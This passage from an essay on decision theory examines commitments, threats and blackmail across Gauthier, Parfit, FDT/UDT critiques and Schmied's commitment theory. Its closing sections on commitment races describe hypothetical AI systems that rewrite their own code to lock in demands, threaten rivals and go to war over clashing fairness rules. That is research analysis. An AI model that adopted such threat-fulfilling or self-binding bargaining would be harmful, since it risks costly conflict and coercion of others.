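MacIntosh also finds it strange that the people who most want to prevent harm can't deter it. In the deterrence example, the leader can't sincerely threaten to retaliate because retaliation would leave her with −150 instead of −100. A vengeful leader who valued an attack followed by retaliation at −90 could make the threat sincerely, and the enemy would believe him and probably not attack. By not threatening, the humane leader avoids a 5% chance of having to do something terrible, but faces a 50% chance of attack instead of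 5%. On MacIntosh's reading, Gauthier's 1994 agents choose intentions that make the worst possible outcome as mild as they can, while his 1984 agents choose intentions that maximise expected utility.

MacIntosh acknowledges that it isn't obvious which rule is better, so he looks for a contradiction instead. Suppose the humane leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. This would protect her country, so she should do it under a theory on which she should do what serves her aims. But the brainwashing would give her an intention that the theory forbids. He concludes that, under the theory, she both should and should not have it done.

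MacIntosh's most serious objection, which he calls the reversion problem, applies to promises too. Before the harvest, the farmer gains by intending to return his neighbour's help. Once she has helped him, his aim is unchanged, but he would now serve it better by intending to refuse. So he would change his mind, and because his neighbour foresees this, neither helps the other. MacIntosh thinks both of Gauthier's theories therefore collapse into the ordinary view they were meant to replace.

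Gauthier can answer that his test doesn't let the farmer ignore his earlier promise when deciding what to do. The farmer has to compare the options that fit the promise with having made no promise, and refusing to help isn't one of those options. In correspondence with MacIntosh, Gauthier replied that a person whose commitments reverted wouldn't be deliberating in the most advantageous way, because others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but asks what keeps the farmer using the test once he has the help. If the only argument for the test is that it serves the farmer's aim, that argument no longer seems to apply after his neighbour has helped him.

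### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to revise her aims. He keeps the ordinary rule that it is rational to do whatever best satisfies the desires one has when acting. But in deterrence cases, the leader can best satisfy her present desires by replacing them. She starts out wanting to minimise all harm, and comes to want to minimise all harm except the harm of carrying out a threat she had to make to deter an attack. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, since retaliating would satisfy her new desires. Similarly, the farmer comes to care more about keeping his word than about saving himself work.

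This solves the reversion problem, because going back to the old desires would frustrate the new ones. The leader would give up retaliation only if she learned that her threat could never have made an attack less likely, or if changing her desires again would serve the new ones. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically, without a hypnotist or a pill, when changing them was the best way to get what she wanted, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence.

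Lewis anticipated part of this proposal in a footnote. If someone implants in herself a desire for revenge that doesn't fit with her other desires, taking revenge is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that desire without serving her desires as a whole. MacIntosh's leader avoids an outright conflict by writing an exception into her aim, but she has still arranged to want something that she earlier wanted to prevent almost above all else.

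Revising one's aims also makes carrying out threats as rational as keeping promises. On this theory, a baron who would gain by sincerely threatening to publish a countess's letters should come to want to publish them if she refuses his demand. The theory recommends a change of preferences that targets of threats have reason to look out for.

### The same cases under TDT, UDT and FDT

Under all three later theories, the farmer should return his neighbour's help if she can tell what he will do, just as the hitchhiker should pay the driver. The farmer has no reason to change his mind after she has helped, because he still treats her help as depending on his decision.

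The theories also recommend drinking the toxin if the scanner's reading depends on what the agent will decide tomorrow. Kavka's story leaves room for doubt about whether it does, because the billionaire pays for the intention and not for the drinking. If people could sincerely intend to drink and then change their minds, tomorrow's decision wouldn't affect the payment, and even an FDT agent wouldn't drink. But an agent who understands her own decision procedure can't intend to drink while knowing that she won't.

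TDT and its successors disagree about the unlucky farmer. A TDT agent takes account of what it has observed, and its decision doesn't control whether it was lucky. It compares 0 for helping with the 5 it would have got if its neighbour had foreseen a refusal and stayed at home, so it refuses. Gauthier's 1994 test compares the same two numbers. A UDT agent ranks whole policies from before the chance event. Always returning help is worth 6.4 and helping only when lucky is worth 5, so the unlucky agent helps even though it gets nothing. An FDT agent that chooses among policies does the same.

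TDT also disagrees with UDT and FDT about retaliation. Suppose the leader learns that this enemy would have attacked whatever she did. A TDT agent treats this as a settled fact, like a coin that has landed heads. It compares −150 for retaliating with −100 for not retaliating, so it doesn't retaliate. UDT and FDT agents compare the policies' averages, −7.5 for retaliating and −50 for not retaliating, so they retaliate.

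| After the event, should the agent … | Gauthier 1984 | Gauthier 1994, single commitment | TDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return the neighbour's help? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| drink the toxin? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| return help when unlucky? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| retaliate against an enemy nobody could have deterred? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Although TDT resembles Gauthier's 1994 test, the two can disagree about retaliation. If a TDT agent believes that the enemy attacks only when he correctly foresees no retaliation, it treats the attack as depending on its own decision. It then does best to decide to retaliate, because the attack would never have come if that were its decision. Under Gauthier's test, an agent should not carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, however well the enemy predicts. Of these theories,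 only the 1994 test applied to single commitments rejects ordinary threats as a class, and it also rejects risky promises. UDT and FDT agents carry out any threat that was worth adopting as a policy.

The 1994 test also leaves some targets open to blackmail. Suppose the target in mechanical blackmail commits to refusing, and a letter arrives by mistake. Refusing will cost her $1,000,000, whereas without the commitment she would have paid $1,000, so under the test she should pay. She therefore can't sincerely commit to refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will write to her on purpose. If she expected enough blackmailers, she could avoid this by adopting a policy of refusing them all. With 2,000 blackmailers, paying every time would cost $2,000,000, so she could refuse one mistaken letter and still be better off than without the policy.

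## If a policy pays, is every act it requires rational?

Gauthier and the defenders of FDT agree that a commitment or policy can make an act rational, even when a different act would now leave the agent better off. Many philosophers deny this. They accept that it can be rational to turn yourself into someone who ignores threats, but they think it may still be irrational to ignore a particular threat when it comes. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes this as a contrast between evaluating actions directly and evaluating the procedures people use to deliberate.

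### Parfit's island

Parfit tests the idea with a story about two people on a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. Then one of them makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he enslaves the other man by regularly threatening to explode it. He must leave the slave's life worth living, because otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave can't escape by killing him, since the bomb will go off unless the master regularly dials a secret number.

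The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer. The master could have threatened in advance to disregard any such change, but he foolishly didn't. Once he can see that the slave has changed, he has good reason to stop making threats, since another would only get them both killed. A small risk remains that he will make one anyway. If a free life is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 1 and death 0, the change is worth making as long as that risk is below 99%.

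Parfit also supposes that the slave can't change unless he comes to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. So the slave gets himself to believe it. Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut the slave has just picked. The slave knows that the master will carry out the threat, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and the master blows them both up.

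Parfit thinks the slave was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit makes a similar point with a case called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot a child to prove that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He says that he loves his children and therefore invites the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man begs him to continue. Threats no longer work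 on the man, so the robber can only flee.

Taking the drug was surely rational, but Parfit denies that this makes the man's behaviour under its influence rational too. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit changes the case to meet this reply. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, meaning that the man acts irrationally because of a state it was rational to get into.

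Gauthier himself accepted that beliefs about rationality can be useful without being true. He imagined a demon who rewards people for holding various beliefs about what is rational. Parfit adds that the demon might reward people for believing that only acts done by someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie are rational. Nobody would conclude from the reward that this belief was true.

Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a more general objection. Suppose we start from the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for him, and find that we would do better to believe Gauthier's theory instead. This does not show that Gauthier's theory is true. The two theories conflict, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations about what to believe are not evidence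 for anything.

### Does the coconut story refute FDT?

These arguments succeed against anyone who concludes that a theory is true because believing it is beneficial. Defenders of FDT don't have to reason this way. They can hold from the start that a rational choice is the best output for one's decision function, regardless of which beliefs would be useful. Parfit's story then counts against their view only if we agree that the slave was irrational to refuse.

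The slave's disposition is also cruder than the policy a UDT or FDT agent would choose. Such an agent chooses a response for each situation it might face, including one in which the master has plainly forgotten. If the master would have forgotten whatever the slave's policy was, giving up the coconut in that situation saves the slave's life without encouraging further threats, so it looks better both beforehand and afterwards. This exception is dangerous only if the master can exploit it, perhaps by taking a drug that makes him forget. Likewise, a leader who could reliably recognise enemies that nobody could have deterred might exempt them from retaliation without weakening her deterrent. UDT and FDT favour retaliating against them only if she must choose between always retaliating and never retaliating.

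A target of mechanical blackmail has no such exception. If her policy is to refuse to pay, every letter she receives was sent by mistake. If she instead planned to pay whenever the blackmailer made a mistake, she would therefore pay whenever she got a letter, and the blackmailer would write to her on purpose. To get the benefit of refusing, she has to refuse even when she knows it will ruin her.

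Gauthier argued in 1984 that we can't accept a policy and also reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that a beneficial policy doesn't require the harmful acts. A disposition to refuse protects the target, and the occasional ruinous refusal is an unwelcome side effect. We can want it to be true that the target will refuse, and still think her refusal irrational.

This position is consistent, but it leads to odd advice. If a blackmailer predicts the target's response by simulating her whole decision, she can't be disposed to refuse and then reliably pay. Parfit would have to tell her that paying is rational while hoping, for her sake, that she is disposed to ignore his advice.

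Parfit also objects to Gauthier's revised test, under which acting on a commitment is rational if the agent is better off for having made it. Suppose the slave would have died long ago obeying an order if he had not become a threat-ignorer. He is then better off for having changed, so by the test he should refuse to give up the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed and would free him within minutes. Parfit sees no reason for him to die by acting on a disposition just because it once saved his life.

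Gauthier could ask instead whether it is useful to have the disposition *now*. The slave could then rationally hand over the coconut, but the farmer could also rationally break his promise once his neighbour had helped him, since being trustworthy would no longer do him any good.

### Bomb

Schwarz objects to FDT on the same grounds as Parfit. He doesn't see why it should matter to the victim of his $1 blackmailer that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because for this person "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." FDT's defenders can avoid that example if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes, since an FDT agent would then pay. This reply doesn't help with Bomb, a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, because mistakes in that case are too rare.

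An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes Left she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to see which she would choose. The predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and no one will ever predict her again.

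CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. An FDT agent compares two policies for this situation:

- Take Left: she burns to death with probability 1 in 10²⁴, and otherwise loses nothing.
- Take Right: she is almost certain to lose $100.

Taking Left is better on average unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). Someone who valued it at $10 million would pay only $10⁻¹⁷ to avoid a risk this small. So an FDT agent who places any ordinary value on her life takes Left, even though she can see the bomb there.

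Defenders answer that her policy also governs the far more numerous cases with no bomb. If a trillion trillion agents follow the policy of taking Left, on average one finds a bomb and dies, while the rest pay nothing. If they all follow the policy of taking Right, nearly all of them find a bomb and pay $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) reports this answer but says we have no reason to think these other versions of the agent exist.

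The calculation works even if the other cases it counts don't exist, because the agent could have done it with the probabilities she held before anyone predicted her. Critics accept the calculation but deny that it should matter to someone who can see the bomb.

Another defence of taking Left is that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real person $100 and hurts nobody. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't it. A selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real person's $100 anyway.

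In the LessWrong discussion of that critique, one reader replied that an agent who can tell herself apart from the simulation may choose differently from it, which would make the simulation a poor predictor. The reader also cares about the person outside the simulation, and so isn't troubled by the point about selfishness. But these replies make the verdict on Bomb depend on how the predictor works and whom the agent cares about, and the policy argument was supposed to hold regardless of both.

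Another reader suggested a policy of taking Left unless there is evidence of a bomb. This might work in MacAskill's version, which doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a note. It fails in Schmied's version, where the boxes are transparent and the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The predictor puts a bomb there if it predicts that the agent would then take Right, as this policy requires.

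### Who does better depends on whom we count

Among people who are looking at a bomb, those who take Right do far better, but among everyone the predictor might have tested, those who would take Left do better on average. Schwarz finds the same ambiguity in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Whether the agent sees $1,000,000 or nothing in the second box, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but people who would take only one usually find the million there.

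Yudkowsky and Soares count everyone, which makes sense for someone deciding what kind of agent to be. Schwarz compares this to an engineer asking which decision rule would earn an agent the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks the engineer's question is worth asking but is different from the question of what a blackmailed person should do. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

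FDT agents also consider what others who follow FDT have done. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. A CDT agent with the same father can stay childless and be happier, though he benefits from his father having followed a rule that he doesn't follow himself.

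Bentham's Bulldog offers a case that doesn't depend on a predictor's error. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only those he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, which will be painful and bring them no further benefit. An FDT agent who wakes will cut off her leg when the time comes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because by then she is certain to be awake.

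This case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which the passenger pays the driver after reaching the city. Anyone who thinks it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay needs a reason to say that the sleeper should keep her leg. The size of her loss doesn't seem to be enough of a reason if being awake is worth more than the leg. Gauthier's revised test gives the same result in both cases, since both agents are better off than they would have been without the commitment. But in Bomb the commitment has left the agent worse off, so by that test she may take Right.

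### Does FDT give any answer at all?

Bentham's Bulldog mainly objects that FDT lacks a general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision function, and can't recommend anything without one. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain this dependence for implementations of the same mathematical function, such as an agent and its exact copy, which must logically have the same output. But a predictor will seldom run exactly the agent's algorithm, and FDT's defenders have no account of how one algorithm's output bears on a different one's.

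Suppose the agent's algorithm in fact outputs "one box". To evaluate taking both, she must imagine a mathematical function having an output it can't have, and then ask what the predictor's function would output in that impossible situation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this question has no answer, even in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz had raised a related worry. Mathematicians can derive anything from a false assumption. If FDT agents reason the same way, then from the false assumption that they take both boxes, they can derive both that the second box is empty and that it holds a million.

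The agent might instead rely on correlation and ask what she would expect the predictor to have done if she learned her own output. But she would then refuse to smoke in the cancer-causing lesion case, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a mistake when EDT agents do it. Considering only correlations between algorithms doesn't help either, since an algorithm could check people for the lesion and damage the health of those who have it.

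It may not even be clear whether two machines run the same algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog quotes MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. The foreign machine is computing something different if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive".

One LessWrong reader answered that an agent can use proofs to work out what depends on her decision. Suppose she plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped, and she sits in a red room while he sits in a blue one. She can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does, and that her reasoning would be equally valid with the colours swapped. So if she assumes that she cooperates, she can deduce that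 he does too. The same method works for the calculators, because anyone who knows one machine's output can work out the other's.

This is a good answer for copies in disguise, but it doesn't extend to a predictor who makes her forecast in a quite different way, as a human judge of character does. Another reader pointed out that causal theories have similar gaps, since philosophers also struggle to define an intervention or to decide which imagined world is closest to ours. But people mostly agree about causes in ordinary cases, including the ones in this debate, while they have no comparable agreement about whether a blackmailer's hunch depends on her target's decision function.

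An FDT agent who gets a blackmail letter should pay if the blackmailer chooses her targets by age and occupation, because her choice then doesn't depend on anyone's decision function. If she instead simulates each target's reasoning, her choice does depend on the target's decision function, and the agent should refuse. Real blackmailers presumably do something in between.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the predictor's method shouldn't matter if two methods always yield the same forecast. In one example, the first box holds $3,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and the second holds $1,000. The predictor can look for a gene that matches the agent's choice 99.9% of the time, or run a simulation that errs in exactly the cases where the gene does. On Bentham's Bulldog's reading, an FDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor uses the gene and only one if it uses the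 simulation. A reader replied that she would take both in either case, because a simulation whose errors match the gene's follows the gene and doesn't respond to her decision.

### A theory of commitment

Schmied accepts that most philosophers will never call it rational to take Left, and proposes to stop trying to persuade them. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who might be blackmailed should commit in advance to refusing if she can. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made it refuses a blackmailer's demand for $100 and pays the driver who rescued her, just as an FDT agent would. Decision theorists can go on studying which choices are rational, while commitment theorists would study how best to "force our future selves to be irrational".

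In Schmied's version of Bomb, the agent weeps, lunges for the safe box, finds she can't take it, and burns to death out of loyalty to her earlier self. This is a more general form of Parfit's rational irrationality. Parfit's slave acquires one particular disposition, while the great commitment also covers situations nobody foresaw.

The match with FDT isn't quite exact, because a commitment made today can't affect a prediction based on what the agent was like yesterday. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case, for example, the researcher already has a copy of the trading agent's original code. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to distinguish someone who would make the great commitment from someone who already follows FDT. That seems right, but the problem remains for the trading agent.

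Schmied doesn't favour this framing. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his series, he presents commitment as a starting point and says that the full view needs metaphysical claims, which he goes on to defend. In the comments on Schmied's essay, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" before ruling out a more elegant account on which we should simply do what is rational at all times.

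The question has practical consequences as well as verbal ones. An agent who thinks it irrational to take Left has a reason to look for a way out of her commitment once she sees the bomb. She has no such reason if she thinks it rational, so her commitment may then be easier to keep and easier for others to believe.

### Is a self-defeating theory false?

Yudkowsky's case against CDT relies heavily on the fact that its followers do badly by their own standards and would rewrite themselves if they could. Parfit discusses the same complaint against the self-interest theory. People who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves can lose out, for instance because others won't make agreements with them. He calls the theory indirectly self-defeating for such people, but he doesn't think this refutes it. The theory gives each person the aim that his life go as well as possible, which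 implies that he should acquire a different disposition if it would serve that aim better. If he doesn't and his life goes worse, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient ignores his advice to move to a healthier climate and dies.

Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that only her own happiness matters to how well her life goes, so she thinks working so hard is irrational. But she would be less happy overall if she cared less about her books, because her work would bore her. She therefore has reason to keep a desire that makes her act irrationally.

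If people could acquire the better disposition only by changing their beliefs, the self-interest theory might lead everyone to stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing and argues that it could still be true. He thinks we can only hope that the best theory is one we can go on believing. Yudkowsky's demand for a theory that its followers won't abandon makes sense for a program that can rewrite itself, but if Parfit is right, it isn't evidence about which acts are rational.

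*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) defends theories with a more serious fault. A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people who successfully follow it achieve its aims less well than they would have by acting differently. CDT is directly self-defeating when two copies of a CDT agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

A single person can be in this position. Fullhart borrows the case of a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows that he will be right-wing at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he always acts on his present preferences, he makes both gifts and they cancel out. At both ages he would have preferred to make neither.

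Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory. A self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and provide a standard for criticising what people do. Many philosophers assume that self-defeat is a reason to reject a theory, although most accept that individual self-interest is self-defeating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If he is right, the losses of CDT agents don't show that CDT is false. Nor can we reject FDT merely because one of its followers burns to death in Bomb, or because two of them who each expect the other to yield may crash in Chicken. But Yudkowsky and Soares would lose more than they gain from this, since they defend FDT largely by showing how well its followers do. They would have to rely more on the judgement that taking one box, or cooperating with a copy, is simply the sensible thing to do, and Schwarz has the opposite judgement.

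### What follows for threats

The table applies each view to two cases. In the first, refusing is the better policy for the target. In the second, a policy of carrying out threats would make targets give in.

| View | Target, beforehand | Target, once threatened | Threatener, beforehand | Threatener, once refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each act (Parfit) | Become a refuser, if able | Paying is rational | Become a threat-fulfiller, if able | Backing down is rational |
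| Judge policies (UDT and FDT) | Choose to refuse | Refusing is rational | Choose to carry out threats | Carrying it out is rational |
| Judge commitments separately (Schmied) | Commit to refusing | Refuse, though paying is rational | Commit to carrying out threats | Carry it out, though backing down is rational |

Each view applies the same standard to refusing a threat and to carrying one out. Parfit thinks the slave was irrational to refuse, and by that standard the master was irrational to explode the bomb. Someone who says that an FDT target should accept ruin because her policy was good must also say that a blackmailer should publish by hand and lose $1,000,000 if his policy was also good.

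Schmied illustrates the great commitment with a target who refuses, but a reader noticed that it might also cover demands. The reader asked whether he had just committed himself to always demanding $9 out of $10 in the Ultimatum Game, since it would have been good to have made that commitment. It would have been good only if the other player gives in. Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but an agent must know how others will respond before it can know what the commitment requires.

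If we judge each act separately, it matters a great deal whether people can acquire a disposition they think would be irrational to act on. Gauthier argued that we couldn't intend to retaliate if we believed that retaliating would be irrational. Parfit thinks we sometimes can, though we might need drugs or hypnosis. If people can't acquire such a disposition and can predict each other, the outcome of blackmail matches standard game theory, and only a blackmailer with an automatic program gets paid.

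## What happens when both sides commit before they know the other's demand?

A threatener and a target each do better if the other adapts, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their commitments may be incompatible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). LessWrong contributors had been discussing versions of it since 2009.

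### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo calls the agents who get into these races "consequentialists". He means agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, not followers of the ethical theory of that name. Such agents therefore don't care how their options came about. If someone deliberately makes refusing worse for one of them, it responds as it would if bad weather had made refusing equally bad.

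These agents are bullies, in Kokotajlo's sense, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who thinks this way will keep her lunch money if handing it over would invite more bullying. But concern for reputation may not restrain these agents when the stakes are very high.

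Among agents like this, whoever commits first has a large advantage. If one driver in Chicken throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, he can only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −100, so an agent of this kind swerves. But he also knows the advantage of committing first, and may already be trying to remove his own wheel.

An agent that waits can choose better commitments because it has learned more about the world and its opponents. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass and let the pot grow. Both gain if the pot grows, but each would like to take it just before the other does. Likewise, agents in a commitment race would all gain from thinking for longer, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the others, so they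 may make their most important decisions when they know least.

As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she had no way to bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could bind themselves more easily than people can, because they could alter their own code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He doesn't claim that such commitments will probably lead to disaster, and he describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

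### Being first in reasoning

An agent can win a commitment race without acting earlier in time, because the outcome depends on whose choice depends on whose. As Kokotajlo describes it, each agent learns about the others in its own order, and a coward gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about so far.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box before the agent chooses, but does so according to the agent's policy, so in that sense the agent moves first. The LessWrong essay *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes a version of Chicken with the same structure. The other driver moves first and Alice sees his move, but he can predict her policy perfectly and makes his best reply to it. He dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare whatever he did. A policy of always daring therefore gives Alice the advantage, even though she moves second.

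Two computer programs could be in the same position. Suppose a company launches a program in January that predicts any rival's demand and makes its best reply. In June, a competitor launches a program that demands 90% of every deal without examining its rivals. The June program comes first in the order of reasoning because the January program adapts to it.

Knowing the other side's move can be a disadvantage. Free information doesn't ordinarily hurt an agent, who can ignore it. In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other driver does and then makes her best reply will avoid a crash. But if he can predict that she will do this, he has good reason to dare, and she swerves and gets −1. If she couldn't see his move, he would have to worry about crashing.

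She may lose this advantage even without watching him. Martín Soto, who has worked on formal versions of updatelessness, points out that thinking carefully about what an opponent will do amounts to roughly simulating him. A driver who concludes by reasoning that he is going to dare is in much the same position as one who sees him do it. If she realises this early enough, she has a reason to stop thinking about him and commit at once.

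### Two updateless drivers

An updateless agent does well against an opponent who adapts, like the one in mechanical blackmail. But if both drivers in Chicken are updateless, each chooses a policy without taking the other's demand into account. DiGiovanni argues that this puts them back in an ordinary game of Chicken, where both move at once.

Suppose a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability p. With the payoffs used earlier, her two options are worth:

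- Dare: 5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.
- Swerve: 0 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = p − 1.

Daring is better if 104p is greater than 99, which means that p must be above 99/104, or about 95%. (The earlier threshold of about 97% was for a driver who could share a coin instead.)

If both drivers put the probability that the other swerves (p) at 97%, each expects 1.85 from daring and −0.03 from swerving. So both dare and get −100, the worst outcome in the game, even though each chose the best policy given what they knew beforehand.

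The next table changes only the drivers' beliefs.

| A's confidence that B will swerve | B's confidence that A will swerve | Result | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Both dare | −100 | −100 |
| 97% | 90% | A dares, B swerves | 5 | −1 |
| 90% | 97% | A swerves, B dares | −1 | 5 |
| 90% | 90% | Both swerve | 0 | 0 |

A driver has to be so confident before she dares only because crashing is so much worse than giving way. The stakes are lower in a more recent example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand and find out too late that the other did the same.

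To see how confident they would have to be, suppose that the resource is worth 100. A fight would destroy half of it and give each AI an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 25 to each. An AI that waits gets 50 if the other has also waited, and accepts the remaining 40 if the other has locked in its demand. An AI that locks in its own demand gets 60 if the other has waited. If r is the probability that the other waits, the options are worth:

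- Lock in 60: 60r + 25(1 − r) = 25 + 35r.
- Wait: 50r + 40(1 − r) = 40 + 10r.

Locking in the demand is better whenever r is above 60%. Two AIs that each estimate r at 70% will both lock in their demands, and each will get 25 on average instead of 50.

DiGiovanni argues that very intelligent agents might still fight because they could find too many settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. This is a reply to some people's argument that such agents would never fight, since they could always find at least one. In this example, any division that gives each side more than 25 is better for both than a fight, so either side might hope to get almost 75. A more destructive fight would give both sides a stronger reason to settle, but it would also widen this range, so each would have more to gain by insisting on its own terms.

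### Why the outcome depends on prior beliefs

An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. DiGiovanni and Soto both argue that updatelessness can't end commitment races, because nothing guarantees that two agents' priors will match. If the two drivers shared a prior and knew it, each could work out that the other was doing the same calculation, so neither could remain 97% sure that the other would swerve.

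DiGiovanni argues that bargaining differs from physics, where capable agents would arrive at similar beliefs in the end, because there is no best way to bargain with everybody. A method that works well against agents who yield works badly against agents who don't. Two AIs that have dealt with different opponents may therefore both have learned sensible lessons and still expect different things of each other. They may also have to make important bargains before they become very capable.

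Soto explains that an agent has to decide in advance which facts its actions will respond to. Learning everything it can and then choosing which facts to act on doesn't solve the problem. If that choice depends on what the agent has learned, others can still influence it through what it learns. If it doesn't, the agent is simply following the policy it started with. Responding to more facts helps the agent avoid crashes but makes it easier for others to push around. The best balance depends on what sort of opponents it expects, and therefore on its prior.

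Yudkowsky objected that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information. He said an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes because it will respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed with this description but thought the problem remained. The earlier self still has to decide in advance what to do if it learns that the other driver has committed to daring. It might choose "dare anyway" because it mistakenly expects such drivers to be rare.

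A reader suggested a compromise in which agents remain updateless about what they observe but update on the results of their own reasoning, so that thinking would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that an agent can adopt this rule for itself but can't be sure that its opponents will. An opponent may still commit before thinking any further if it expects to gain by doing so.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will necessarily solve the problem. As a Go program becomes stronger, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents would be better at finding reliable ways to cooperate, and also at finding ways to get slightly more than their share. It would take a further argument to show that the first ability will grow faster than the second.

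### Possibilities an agent had not considered

Some early commitments are mistakes. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about fairness and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard ways to define a fair bargain. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents are dividing ten litres of fuel, and one can use all ten but the other can use only five. If every usable litre is equally valuable to its owner, the Nash solution gives them five litres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky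 solution gives them 6⅔ and 3⅓, so each gets two thirds of what it can use. If the agent that can use all ten litres commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other commits to the Nash solution, they will demand 11⅔ litres between them, even though both are trying to be fair.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay proposed that agents attach conditions to their commitments, so that they could back out if they learned something important. Kokotajlo replied that it takes a long time to think of the right conditions. In the meantime, an agent may realise that some opponent will threaten it regardless, and a cowardly agent will then add an exception for that opponent.

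*Open-minded updatelessness* offers a more general method, for agents who have failed to think of a possibility rather than misjudged its probability. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its policy even if it later thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then follows the policy that would have looked best given that probability, among those consistent with what it has already done. On hearing of the other rule, each of the agents dividing the fuel could ask what it would have committed to if it had known about both.

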